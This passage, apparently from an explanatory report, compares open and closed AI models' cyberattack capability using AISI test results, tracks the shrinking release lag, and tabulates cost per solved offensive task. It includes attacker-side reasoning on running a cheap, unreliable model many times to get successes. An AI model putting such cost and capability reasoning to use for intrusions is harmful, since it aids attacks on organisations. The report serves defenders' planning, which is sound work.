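In mid-2026, AISI estimated this lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It tested two open models, giving each five attempts at 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

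Both did worse on whole networks. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5. This suggests that open models catch up sooner on separate skills than on long operations, though AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has few ranges.

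Open models now trail the best closed ones by less time, which leaves defenders less time to prepare, but the gap in ability is about the same. When the horizon doubled every 8 months, a lag of 8 months left open models with half the horizon of the best closed ones. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, a lag of 5.5 months leaves them with slightly less than half.

Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre cites a lag of 4 to 6 months and expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027, according to Help Net Security. AISI's range similarly puts an equivalent open model between January and April 2027, counting from September 2026, when Irregular reported on GPT-6 Astra. AISI cautioned that it can't predict from its results whether open models will reproduce the jump that began with Mythos Preview. If the usual lag had held for that model, an open equivalent would have appeared between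 August and November 2026.

Open models are also cheaper. The table uses AISI's figures, based on the developers' advertised prices.

| Model | Run of 100 million tokens | Average cost per solved short task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | about $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

Each open model's task cost is compared with that of the Claude model above it, on tasks that both solved every time. DeepSeek V4-Pro solved the same tasks as Opus 4.5 for about 1/45 of the price, which helps explain why criminals who use ARTEX mostly choose DeepSeek models.

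An attacker can make up for a cheap model's unreliability by running it many times. One long Opus run costs as much as 71 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro, and if the cheaper model succeeded in one run out of 50, each success would cost about $60. But if it lacks an ability that the target requires, all 71 runs will fail.

Costs are also falling for the most capable models. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy at about 40% of its predecessor's cost. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's successful attacks on real products were substantially cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol's, assuming the same price per token. IAPS cites Epoch AI research showing that the computing power needed for a given level of language ability falls by a factor of two to three each year.

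As costs fall, even a noisy agent becomes good enough for attackers who don't care which companies they break into. Haigh advises organisations to patch flaws within hours and to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. With a lag of 4 to 7 months between a new capability's first appearance and its release to everyone, a company that reviews its defences once a year could miss the whole period.
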